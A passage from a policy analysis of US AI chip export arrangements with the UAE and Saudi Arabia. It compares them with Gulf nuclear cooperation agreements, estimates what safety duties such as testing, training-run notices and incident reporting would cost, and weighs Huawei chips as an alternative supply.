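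Under the agreement, the United States and Saudi Arabia will spend two years studying enrichment. If both then agree in writing, a plant in Saudi Arabia using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, or to 20% after a further study. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. IAEA inspectors would get extra access at 24 hours' notice, but only to sites where the two countries cooperate. They apparently would not gain the right to visit undeclared sites. Two side letters remain classified.

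Supporters also have a reasonable case. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi considers the inspection terms satisfactory. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the deal keeps Saudi Arabia from building its programme with China or Russia. As a senator, however, Rubio wrote a bill with Edward Markey that would have required both the Additional Protocol and an end to enrichment. Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley are now trying to block the agreement, which they call "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

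As of early December 2026, the agreement was due to take effect after December 14 unless both chambers of Congress voted to stop it, which looked unlikely. President Trump has said that Saudi Arabia must first recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, although the agreement contains no such condition. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, told CNN (2026) that nothing obliges the administration to finalise the agreement after Congress reviews it. Even if it takes effect, the Democratic majorities elected in November could make it difficult to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

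Rubio's warning about China and Russia is fairly persuasive for reactors, since companies from both countries were among the four that Saudi Arabia had asked to bid. It is weaker for enrichment. The Arms Control Association points out that neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology and Russia's Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors. Washington seems to have given way partly because it wanted the contracts. In a report to Congress quoted by the Associated Press, the administration said earlier "inaction and indecision" had let competitors get ahead.

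The administration also notes in its risk assessment that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". This is awkward for the administration because the Commerce Department had approved chips for Humain nine months before Congress received the assessment.

| | UAE nuclear agreement, 2009 | Saudi nuclear agreement, 2026 | Gulf chip arrangements, 2024–2026 |
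|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the most dangerous work | No enrichment or reprocessing in the UAE | Enrichment possible after a study, if both governments agree | No public limit on training frontier models |
| Inspection | IAEA, with the Additional Protocol | IAEA, with extra access only at sites covered by the agreement | BIS monitors security, with no public provision for safety inspections |
| Role of Congress | Could block the agreement | Can block the agreement | No equivalent review and vote |
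| Public text | Yes | Yes, except for two side letters | Only the July 2026 UAE rule in full |

### Lessons for a chip agreement

The Saudi agreement kept the terms that the Atomic Energy Act requires. It dropped the promise not to enrich uranium, which had been US policy but never law. The Additional Protocol had some legal protection, because under a defence law for fiscal year 2020 a president who doesn't require it must send Congress a report and normally wait 90 days. The Trump administration sent the report and went ahead without requiring the protocol. AI safety duties have no such protection, so an administration can leave them out without explaining why.

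Congress could pass a similar law for large chip exports. The law could let an agreement that includes the three safety duties take effect unless Congress objects, but require Congress to vote to approve any agreement without them. A future president could still ask for an exception, but would have to defend it in public.

The UAE agreement also suggests that US negotiators could start with promises the buyer has already made. The United States turned the UAE's policy on enrichment into a legal obligation, and it could do the same with G42's safety framework. The UAE has also benefited from its nuclear promise. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* still advertises the "gold standard" agreement and calls the country's programme a global model. Humain has no published framework to start from, so negotiations with Saudi Arabia would probably be harder.

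If the UAE accepted AI safety duties, it would probably ask for another equal-treatment clause. G42 could then agree to test its models without worrying that Humain would get the same chips on easier terms. But under such a clause, Washington might have to offer the UAE any concession it later made to Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association thinks the UAE could use the 2009 clause to renegotiate its nuclear terms now that Saudi Arabia has a better offer. Washington could reduce this risk by negotiating with both countries together. The obvious times to do so would be G42's renewal and Humain's next licence.

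The Obama administration hoped the UAE agreement would become a model for the region, but by 2013 it had decided to judge each country separately. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains only a political statement in its preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel abroad. In November 2025 Trump dropped American opposition to enrichment in South Korea. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, warns in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Saudi deal sets "negative precedents for other states".

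The UAE nuclear agreement gave critics a standard for judging later deals. Representative Brad Sherman demanded the same safeguards for Saudi Arabia, according to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*. With chips, the lenient deals came first, so any buyer that Washington asks to test its models can reply that G42 got its chips without a public requirement to do so.

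Saudi Arabia also showed that a buyer can win a negotiation by waiting, but a chip buyer would find that much harder. Saudi Arabia could still build the same kind of power station after eighteen years without an American reactor, whereas an AI company would fall well behind after even two years without new chips. If Humain could not get comparable chips elsewhere, and American officials were also willing to wait, the US would have more leverage over the company than it had over the Saudi nuclear programme.

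Dropping a condition doesn't guarantee sales either. The Bush administration argued that its nuclear agreement with India, which needed exemptions from the usual terms, would lead to reactor sales. The Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal took effect in 2008.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An inspector can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, and 20% will mean the same thing in 2040 as it does now. The closest equivalent in AI is a threshold for training runs, such as 10²⁶ operations, which is just as easy to write into an agreement. But it is a much poorer guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Whether a model gives real help with a pathogen is also partly a matter of judgement. Nobody could therefore define dangerous AI work clearly enough for a state to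 renounce it in a single clause, as the UAE did with enrichment.

The IAEA already had inspectors and established methods when the UAE signed its agreement. By September 2026, the Additional Protocol was in force in 146 countries. No international body has similar powers over AI developers or data centers, and CAISI has no general right to inspect them abroad.

The extra inspections in the Saudi nuclear agreement cover only sites where Saudi Arabia and the United States work together. Duties on American cloud operators would leave a similar gap, because they would miss clusters that Humain runs itself. However, large clusters are harder to hide than uranium-enriching centrifuges, which can fit into small or underground sites.

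Chips also wear out or become outdated much faster than reactors. If they last three to five years, a chip agreement as long as the UAE's 30-year nuclear agreement would cover six to ten generations of them. The United States has leverage because it can withhold replacements, so a right to demand old chips back would be of little use. A threshold written for one generation might also make no sense for the next. A chip agreement should probably last only a few years before renewal.

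The UAE could give up enrichment fairly easily because it could buy fuel from other countries. The equivalent in AI would be to give up training frontier models and rent American ones instead. Saudi officials would probably refuse, given their plans for national models. Requirements for testing, notice and incident reporting would be much less demanding. They are closer to the Additional Protocol, which requires openness but doesn't ban enrichment, and which Saudi Arabia also refused.

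## What safety duties would add to the price of a deal

A government or company that wants American chips will accept Washington's terms only if the chips are still worth more to it, after everything it has to do to get them, than its outside option (what it could get by refusing). As a formula:

V − S − I − D > O

Here V is the value of the American chips to the recipient, S the cost of the security conditions, I the cost of the investment pledges, D the cost of the safety duties, and O the value of the outside option.

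Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chips are worth 100 to the recipient, the security conditions cost it 10, the investment pledges cost it 25 and its best alternative to the deal is worth 40. The recipient is then 25 better off with the deal, so it would accept safety duties that cost less than 25 in total. If reporting incidents costs 1, giving notice of training runs costs 2 and testing models costs 7, the recipient can accept all three and still be 15 better off. A limit on training runs that cost 30 would be enough on its own to make it refuse the deal.

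If Washington also insists that the recipient's main AI company become American, at a cost of 20, only 5 is left. That is still enough for incident reports and notices but not for testing, even though testing costs no more than before.

Real values are harder to find. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Humain was approved for 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Just Security estimates would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At Stargate's rate, that data center would cost around $3 billion. A company that spends that much presumably expects to get more back, so $3 billion is a reasonable figure to compare with the cost of safety duties.

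### What recipients have already paid

The Gulf states and their companies have accepted a long list of demands:

- **Distance from China.** No public figure shows what it cost G42 to remove its Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese holdings. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, as Reuters reports. It has also responded when American officials objected to particular Chinese transactions, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told Congress, according to Combs.
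- **Matching data centers.** If the UAE matches all 5 gigawatts of its planned campus in the United States, as it promised, the bill will be about $150 billion at Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt.
- **Other investment.** The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge probably includes the data centers. Saudi Arabia has pledged almost $1 trillion.
- **Inspections and reporting.** Besides accepting the requirements in Humain's November 2025 licence, Saudi Arabia had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to a document that Alper and Nellis of Reuters described in March 2026.
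- **Delay.** G42 and Humain waited six months after the May 2025 announcements for their first large approvals. The UAE waited 14 months for its rule.

The face value of the investment pledges, which makes any safety duty look small, overstates what they cost. The UAE will own American assets and earn a return on them, so its pledge costs it only the extra return it could have earned by investing elsewhere. If the American investments returned one percentage point less a year than the alternatives (an invented figure), the full $1.4 trillion would cost the UAE $14 billion a year. It would cost nothing if the UAE had wanted to buy the same assets anyway.

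Critics suspect that an investment in a Trump family company was another payment for chip access. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, a group including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, G42's controlling owner, agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the family. Hindustan Times reports that Democrats see a major conflict of interest, while the White House denies any. Nobody has shown that the investment bought chip access, so it shouldn't be counted in the price of the deal. But it could make the deal less secure, because Democratic lawmakers have promised to investigate.

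### What each safety duty would cost

The estimates below are for a company like Humain with 35,000 chips. They are rough, and the workings follow the table.

| Duty | Money | Time | Secrecy | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | About $50,000 per incident | No delay to ordinary work | Reveals what went wrong | Low |
| Notice of large training runs | About $60,000 a year, possibly several times more | None if the company files while planning the run | Reveals the size and dates of future runs | Fairly low |
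| Testing frontier models | About $9 million a year | Perhaps a month before a release | High if outsiders test thoroughly | Moderate, since foreigners may judge a national model |
| Limiting training runs | About $60 million for each month a site stands idle, or the value of a model the company can't build | Lasts as long as the limit | Low | High |

The best official estimate of the work notices would require comes from a reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that owners of very large computing clusters and developers planning to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or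 about 333 hours each, according to SIIA (2024), a software industry association.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) allows $350,000 a year, including overheads, for each technical employee at CAISI. At that rate, which is $175 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, those hours of work on the notices would cost about $58,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that its members thought BIS had underestimated the work. Even ten times as many hours would cost less than $600,000, or about 0.02% of a $3 billion site.

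An incident report that took 300 hours to prepare would cost about the same as a year of notices. Incident reporting is still probably the cheapest duty, because a company with no serious incidents files nothing and never has to reveal its plans. A company would need someone on call to meet a short deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists reporting windows of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Using New York's window would spare American developers a separate procedure for the Gulf.

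Reports can embarrass a company and might drive away customers, so it has a reason to keep quiet, but the customers would probably want to know.

Testing costs more because it needs specialists. A team of 20 at IFP's rate would cost $7 million a year. With IFP's allowances for other overheads, outside contractors and computing power, the total would be about $9 million. Companies may pay higher salaries than CAISI, but for a developer that already tests its models, only part of this would be new spending.

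Running the tests is fairly cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that one large comparison, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, costs around $40,000, and that repeating each test eight times to check that the results are reliable would raise that to $320,000. These benchmarks measure general skills such as coding and web browsing. Tests for bioweapon risk also need biologists and secure facilities, so they could cost much more.

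How significant $9 million is depends on how much the developer spends on training. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explanation of the California law, cites an expert estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. For a company that trained one such model a year, the testing team would add roughly a tenth to that cost. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, so testing would add only a few percent. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) made a similar comparison for the evaluations and paperwork in an early draft of the European law, and concluded that the costs would not hinder innovation in cutting-edge models.

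The loss of secrecy from testing is harder to reduce. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time to do rigorous work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public information under secure conditions. A Gulf developer could protect its secrets by showing American testers very little, but then the tests would be less useful to Washington.

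### Why a training limit costs the most

Of these duties, only a training limit could stop a company from using its chips as it wants. If Humain's $3 billion site lasted four years, a month of standing idle would cost the company about $62 million in lost use. That estimate is probably too high, since the building would outlast the chips and Humain could use the chips to serve customers instead. The larger loss would be the national model Humain had planned to train.

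How much a limit on training compute would add to a deal's price depends on where Washington set it. Humain's 35,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month but would need 11 months to reach 10²⁷, so a limit of 10²⁷ would restrict it very little today. G42 would reach 10²⁷ in under four months with the 100,000 chips a year it has reportedly sought. A fixed limit would also become more restrictive over time, because companies keep buying more chips and spending more on each model. According to Poleg's data, the cost of a frontier training run has risen about tenfold since 2023.

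American officials have considered something close to a training limit for security reasons. Under the draft chip rule that Alper and Nellis saw, buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided a licence by using software that stopped them from linking the chips into a larger cluster. A small buyer would have lost little, since it couldn't have trained a frontier model anyway, but Humain would be giving up much more under such a limit.

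### What Washington would pay

Money is the easiest requirement for Washington to meet. CAISI has about $15 million a year, and IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. A more limited version of that work would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million in the president's 2027 budget request. Ten extra specialists for Gulf models would add about $4.5 million on IFP's assumptions. Without extra money, work on Gulf models would leave CAISI's staff less time for American and Chinese ones.

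According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA may need billions of dollars over ten years to administer mandatory reports of cyber incidents, although the benefits are likely to be far larger. But CISA's scheme covers critical infrastructure across the United States, whereas a Gulf agreement would cover a handful of AI companies, so a small office could probably handle the reports.

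Talks about safety could also delay chip sales. If we assume that American suppliers were due $2 billion from the Humain site and could earn 5% a year on the money, each month's delay would cost them about $8 million. They would lose less if other customers wanted the chips immediately, and much more if Humain bought from someone else.

The bigger drawback for Washington is that it might have to give up something else to get a safety duty. It already wants investment, distance from China, military support and perhaps an American G42, and each of these reduces what the recipient gains from the deal. The March draft would have required foreign buyers to offer investment or security guarantees for 200,000 chips or more. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at IFP, told Alper and Nellis that the draft's worldwide reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over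 allies more than security. Gulf officials could suspect the same of a safety duty if it came with another request for investment.

Washington could make safety duties easier for the UAE to accept by dropping the idea of making G42 American. EnterpriseAM describes Emirati leaders as choosing between keeping control of a "technological crown jewel" and keeping access to the best chips. Filing notices and testing models would be a small sacrifice compared with giving up that control. But officials worried mainly about China might refuse the exchange, because American ownership would give Washington more than safety duties would, including more control over security.

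The UAE can also push back. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own parts of G42 and have influence in Washington. Emirati investors have also put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. EnterpriseAM argues that these ties give the administration a strong reason to keep supplying chips, which would make a threat to withhold them over an untested model less convincing.

On the other hand, safety duties might make a deal last longer. Just Security argues that the UAE's new status could be vulnerable if Washington's leadership changes, partly because the United States asked for so little in return. A Democratic Congress might more readily support an agreement that required testing and incident reporting. If so, the recipient's spending on safety would also make its chip supply more dependable.

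### How the war changed the bargain

Before the Iran war, the Gulf's main attractions were fast construction and cheap energy. Connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States, according to a model cited by Just Security. When the model also includes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year, returns in the UAE probably fall below those in the United States.

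On a $3 billion site, that insurance would cost $15 million a year, well above the estimate for a testing team. The owner would also have to protect the building. Security consultants estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, EnterpriseAM reports, and advanced security can account for up to 5% of construction costs. The UAE is also considering air defences and underground data centers. Testing looks inexpensive by comparison, but Gulf companies now have less money to spare.

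In the invented example, the war might reduce the value of the chips from 100 to 80. With the outside option still at 40, the recipient would have room for safety duties costing less than 5. But Iranian missiles could also hit a Gulf data center full of Chinese chips. If that risk lowered the outside option to 30, the room would rise to 15, enough for all three of the cheaper duties. The outside option might fall by less, because Iran has threatened companies it considers complicit with the United States and Israel, and a site with Chinese chips could be a less likely target.

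The war also changed what Washington wanted. The UAE had lobbied against starting it, but after Iran attacked, it carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times. American officials then rewarded the UAE with chips. The UAE can reasonably say it has already earned the chips by fighting beside the United States. Washington would also find it awkward to cut off an ally's chips over a late incident report while it still needed that ally's help.

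American technology companies have their own reasons to want the deals to continue. They are exploring moving some of their demand for computing power abroad, and both Gulf states hope to attract it, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. But the boards of some international developers have become more cautious about new projects there, a consultant says in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

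The war has probably made a multi-year approval more valuable to G42, because a company that pays extra for blast-resistant concrete, backup power and insurance needs several years of chips to earn the money back. Granting one in exchange for the three cheaper duties would cost Washington little money, but Washington would give up the chance to ask for something else a few months later.

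## Whether Chinese chips and cloud services give recipients an alternative

In the invented example, a recipient that refused Washington's terms still had an alternative worth 40. The real alternative would mostly be Chinese, and its value depends on what the recipient wants to use it for. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could probably equip a government that wants to run a free Chinese model for its civil servants, but it could not come close to replacing the chips that Washington has approved for G42 and Humain.

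### How much Huawei can make

Huawei planned to release its most advanced chip, the Ascend 950DT, in the last quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* gives its speed as 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and a little over a fifth of the B300's. Nvidia's newest chip, the R200, is about 17 times as fast. (Tom's Hardware also gives the H200 about twice the speed that its TPP is based on, probably by counting a mode that skips zeros, so some of its comparisons make Huawei look worse than it should.)

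Huawei's yearly output is harder to establish because the public figures are mostly plans. Gao (2025) reported in *Huawei doubles AI chip output* that, as of September 2025, the company intended to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that by May 2026 it was aiming for roughly 750,000 of the 950PR, which is as fast as the 950DT but has slower memory. The two figures can't be added because they come from different dates and the chips probably draw on the same factory capacity.

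Measured by 8-bit speed, 750,000 of the newer chips would equal about 163,000 B300s. That is just above the Institute for Progress's 2026 estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei, compared with about 6.89 million from the United States. David Feith quotes the estimate in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

The Gulf's orders are large compared with Huawei's output. The November 2025 licences for G42 and Humain allow 70,000 GB300s in total. Supplying the same computing power would take at least 44% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, and possibly more than all of it. The 500,000 chips a year reported for the UAE would provide three to eight times the computing power of Huawei's entire output.

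*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), assumes much more generously that Huawei produces two million chips in 2026, but still puts Huawei's total computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. CFR was arguing for keeping American export controls, so it had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but Huawei itself complains of shortages.

One of the main shortages is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. US export controls keep South Korean and American suppliers from selling the latest HBM to China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made HBM. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte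 to grow from nearly three times to nine. Huawei would therefore still trail by a factor of about 100 in total computing power (11 × 9 = 99). Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as it gets from domestic suppliers would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Scarce memory has also made Chinese chips expensive. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% above its quotes two months earlier. Cambricon, another Chinese chip maker, raised its prices too.

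Huawei supplies few of its AI chips to foreign buyers. That month, Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company could not satisfy even Chinese demand and did not plan to expand abroad on a large scale. He added that it supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

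The supply of Chinese chips could improve. Huawei expects to release its next chip, the 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and expects it to be twice as fast as the 950DT. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, has been working to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years. But the 960DT would only roughly match Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit calculations, and Nvidia's best chip is already almost nine times as fast as that.

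### Running a model and training one

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released such a model, V4, and adapted it to Huawei's chips and to CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. DeepSeek and Huawei have therefore already done much of the software work for a foreign government that only wants to use the model.

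The hardware is also adequate for this. A chip running a model must repeatedly read the weights from memory, so memory speed often matters as much as arithmetic speed. The 950DT has about half the B300's memory and reads it at half the speed, a much smaller gap than in arithmetic. V4 has up to a trillion weights, so eight 950DTs could hold a copy at one byte per weight.

In Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026), Huawei's offer to Egypt comes to 2,008 Ascend chips. If they were 950DTs, Egypt could hold about 250 copies of V4, which would be plenty for a lot of government work. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on the same chips, at 40% of their rated speed, would take:

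10²⁶ ÷ (2,008 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸ seconds

That is almost four years.

To match the speed of Humain's 35,000 GB300s, Huawei would have to deliver about 161,000 950DTs. At September's price, the cards alone would cost $6 billion, about twice the estimate for Humain's whole data center with American chips. They would also use much more electricity, though this matters less in the Gulf, where energy is cheap. Huawei may be able to fill an order of that size, since DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. But Humain would compete with DeepSeek and other Chinese customers for the same chips.

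Chinese developers have not shown that they can train models without Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training, though they use more Chinese chips to run their models. If DeepSeek still needs Nvidia chips for training even with help from Huawei's engineers, Humain would probably struggle to train without them. Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027. Their results will be a better guide to the chip's usefulness than its rated speed.

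### Chinese offers and American warnings

The State Department responded to Huawei's bid in Egypt by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Only 2,008 chips were at stake, so American officials evidently take Huawei's offers seriously despite its shortages.

Malaysia has come closest to placing a large public order. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under domestic control, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The government was considering the older chip because the 950 series was still in limited production. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, notes that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. At September's price, the entire budget would buy about 13,000 950DTs,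 with the combined 8-bit speed of about 2,900 B300s.

The Business Times wrote that Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, which implies that no Gulf government had publicly done so by September.

Chinese companies are better established in the Gulf as cloud providers than as chip suppliers. Lawfare found that Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a big data platform in Riyadh, and that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform for government services relied on Tencent Cloud. These contracts don't show that either government runs AI on Huawei's chips, because a cloud company can use other suppliers' hardware. But a ministry could move some of its AI work to a Chinese provider it already knows without buying chips.

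In 2025 the Trump administration tried to make Huawei's chips risky to use by warning that using the 910C could violate US export regulations. The legal basis is presumably the American technology behind the chip, as it is for US controls on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The warning matters most to companies that also want American chips. G42, for example, might save money by using Huawei's chips for routine work, but it could lose its place on the approved-entity list and with it the American chips it needs for training.

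### Which safety duties a buyer could escape

A recipient could train models on American chips and serve its customers on Chinese ones. The table compares that arrangement with a complete switch to Chinese chips, assuming the duties cover only American chips and the companies that run them.

| Duty | Train on American chips, run models on Chinese ones | Use only Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Escapes for a downloaded model that it adapts and runs on Chinese chips, but not for a model it trains on American chips | Escapes, but would struggle to train a frontier model |
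| Notice of large training runs | Does not escape | Escapes, but would seldom have a large run to report |
| Limits on large training runs | Does not escape | Escapes the rule, but would probably lack the chips to exceed the limit |
| Reporting serious incidents | Escapes for incidents on Chinese chips | Escapes |

Incident reporting is the easiest duty to avoid by switching to Chinese chips, because an AI agent doesn't need frontier-scale hardware to break into a hospital's computers. A downloaded model running on a few dozen Huawei chips might be enough. A reporting law in the host state would close most of this gap, since it could cover Chinese chips too. A company could then avoid reporting only by moving abroad or by persuading its government to give up the American deal.

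Huawei is unlikely to ask for safety tests unprompted. Reuters reported that Huawei's Xu said Chinese AI was not yet powerful enough to see frontier risks (*Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks*, 2026). The story appeared on the day he spoke about exports.

A limit on training runs would be hard to escape, but it could make American chips less attractive. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei is greatest in large training runs. If Washington forbade them, Humain could use the chips only for smaller training runs and serving customers, work for which Huawei's chips are a more reasonable substitute. Requiring notices and tests would leave most of the American advantage in place.

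### American chips for Chinese companies

US policy also affects how many chips Huawei has to spare. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that BIS had approved 879,868 American AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the committee's chair, Brian Mast, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records. The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent's share was 150,000, and Alibaba's was 75,000.

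If all of them matched the H200, their combined computing power would equal that of about 382,000 B300s. That is more than five times the amount licensed for the Gulf in November 2025 and at least twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Chinese companies that received them would need fewer Ascend chips, so Huawei could sell more abroad. Tencent might also have better computing power to offer foreign customers, although the January 2026 rule would require it to screen those customers. Both effects would give Gulf buyers a better alternative, which would weaken Washington's position in talks about safety obligations.

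A reasonable counterargument is that selling Nvidia's H200 to China might, over several years, leave Gulf buyers with a worse Chinese alternative. When BIS announced the January rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the chip to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to write software for Huawei's. Huawei would also lose some sales that could fund the development of better chips.

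So far, however, neither effect can have been large, because few of the chips seem to have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reporting that Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists several of the largest orders, which the records mark as "not shipped". Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are therefore a poor measure of how many Huawei chips American sales have freed for export.

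### What G42 gave up

People who worry that strict terms will drive buyers to China can point to Egypt and Malaysia. Both governments considered Huawei despite its slower chips, and Malaysia did so after an explicit American warning. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said that his country doesn't want to be only a consumer of foreign technology. A government that cares about control might accept a slower chip to avoid reporting on its AI projects to Washington.

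Those who think the Chinese alternative is weak can point to G42, which gave up its Huawei equipment and Chinese holdings when it had no guarantee of 35,000 American chips, let alone licence-free access. G42 would be unlikely to return to Huawei just to avoid filing a notice before a training run.

G42's break with China was incomplete. Lawfare reports that control of the Chinese holdings passed to a new investment vehicle, and that the UAE's national security adviser controls both it and G42. So Abu Dhabi kept an interest in Chinese technology while G42 benefited from having sold. The break shows that G42 preferred American chips on the terms it expected at the time, but not how it would respond to a limit on what it could train.

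Both readings can be right, but about different buyers. Huawei can supply a government that wants 2,000 chips to run a downloaded model, but most of the safety duties would hardly affect that government. Incident reporting is the exception, because it matters for small buyers too. A buyer that wants 100,000 chips to train its own models would be subject to all the duties, and Huawei can meet very little of its needs. The threat to switch to Huawei is therefore least convincing from the buyers whose training runs matter most for safety.

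### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

The UAE probably has the most to lose by switching to Chinese suppliers. Its 5-gigawatt plan depends on American chips and tenants, and G42 can already buy those chips without a licence. Chinese cloud services could take over some government work, but they could not replace OpenAI at Stargate UAE. The UAE's best alternative to accepting new American terms may be to keep its present ones for as long as it can.

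Saudi Arabia has a little more reason to consider China. Humain still needs licences, so Washington could delay its chips more easily, and the Saudi government already works with Huawei Cloud. But Humain wants to train national models, and training is the use Huawei's chips are least suited to. A Saudi ministry might use Huawei to run an Arabic chatbot while Humain kept buying from Nvidia.

Malaysia's data centers differ in that about half of their 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Chinese companies have reportedly rented there because Malaysian data centers can legally operate advanced American chips that the companies can't import into China. The November remote access rule directly threatens this business. Switching to Huawei chips would not save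 much of it, because Chinese companies would then have much less reason to rent abroad.

That may explain Malaysia's mild response. Six days after the rule took effect, Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said, "We will comply," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. American investment is another reason to comply. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* reports that the United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, compared with China's 38 billion.

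Malaysia's 2-billion-ringgit project would be a useful test of whether Chinese chips are a viable alternative, because the government would be choosing a supplier after Washington had tightened its terms. An order for Huawei chips, delivered on time, would be better evidence than reports of talks. But it would show that strict terms had pushed Malaysia away only if Malaysia had turned down a comparable American offer because of those terms. A person familiar with the government's discussions told The Business Times that the government regards the choice as purely commercial, so the prices and delivery dates of both offers would matter.

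The strongest evidence that Huawei's chips give the Gulf states an alternative would be a large model trained on them outside China, with enough detail to show how many chips it took and how often they failed. Humain would also need a firm delivery date for tens of thousands of the chips. If Huawei could offer both, Washington would have to be more careful about the conditions it attached to American chips.

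## Whether the United States can fairly ask abroad for what it does not require at home

If Washington asked the UAE to make G42 test its models and report serious incidents, an Emirati negotiator could truthfully reply that no federal law makes OpenAI do either. The UAE's lack of a strong Chinese alternative to American chips wouldn't weaken that argument. But the argument has less force against incident reporting, which California already requires of large developers, than against notice of training runs, which neither California nor the federal government requires.

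### American rules in December 2026

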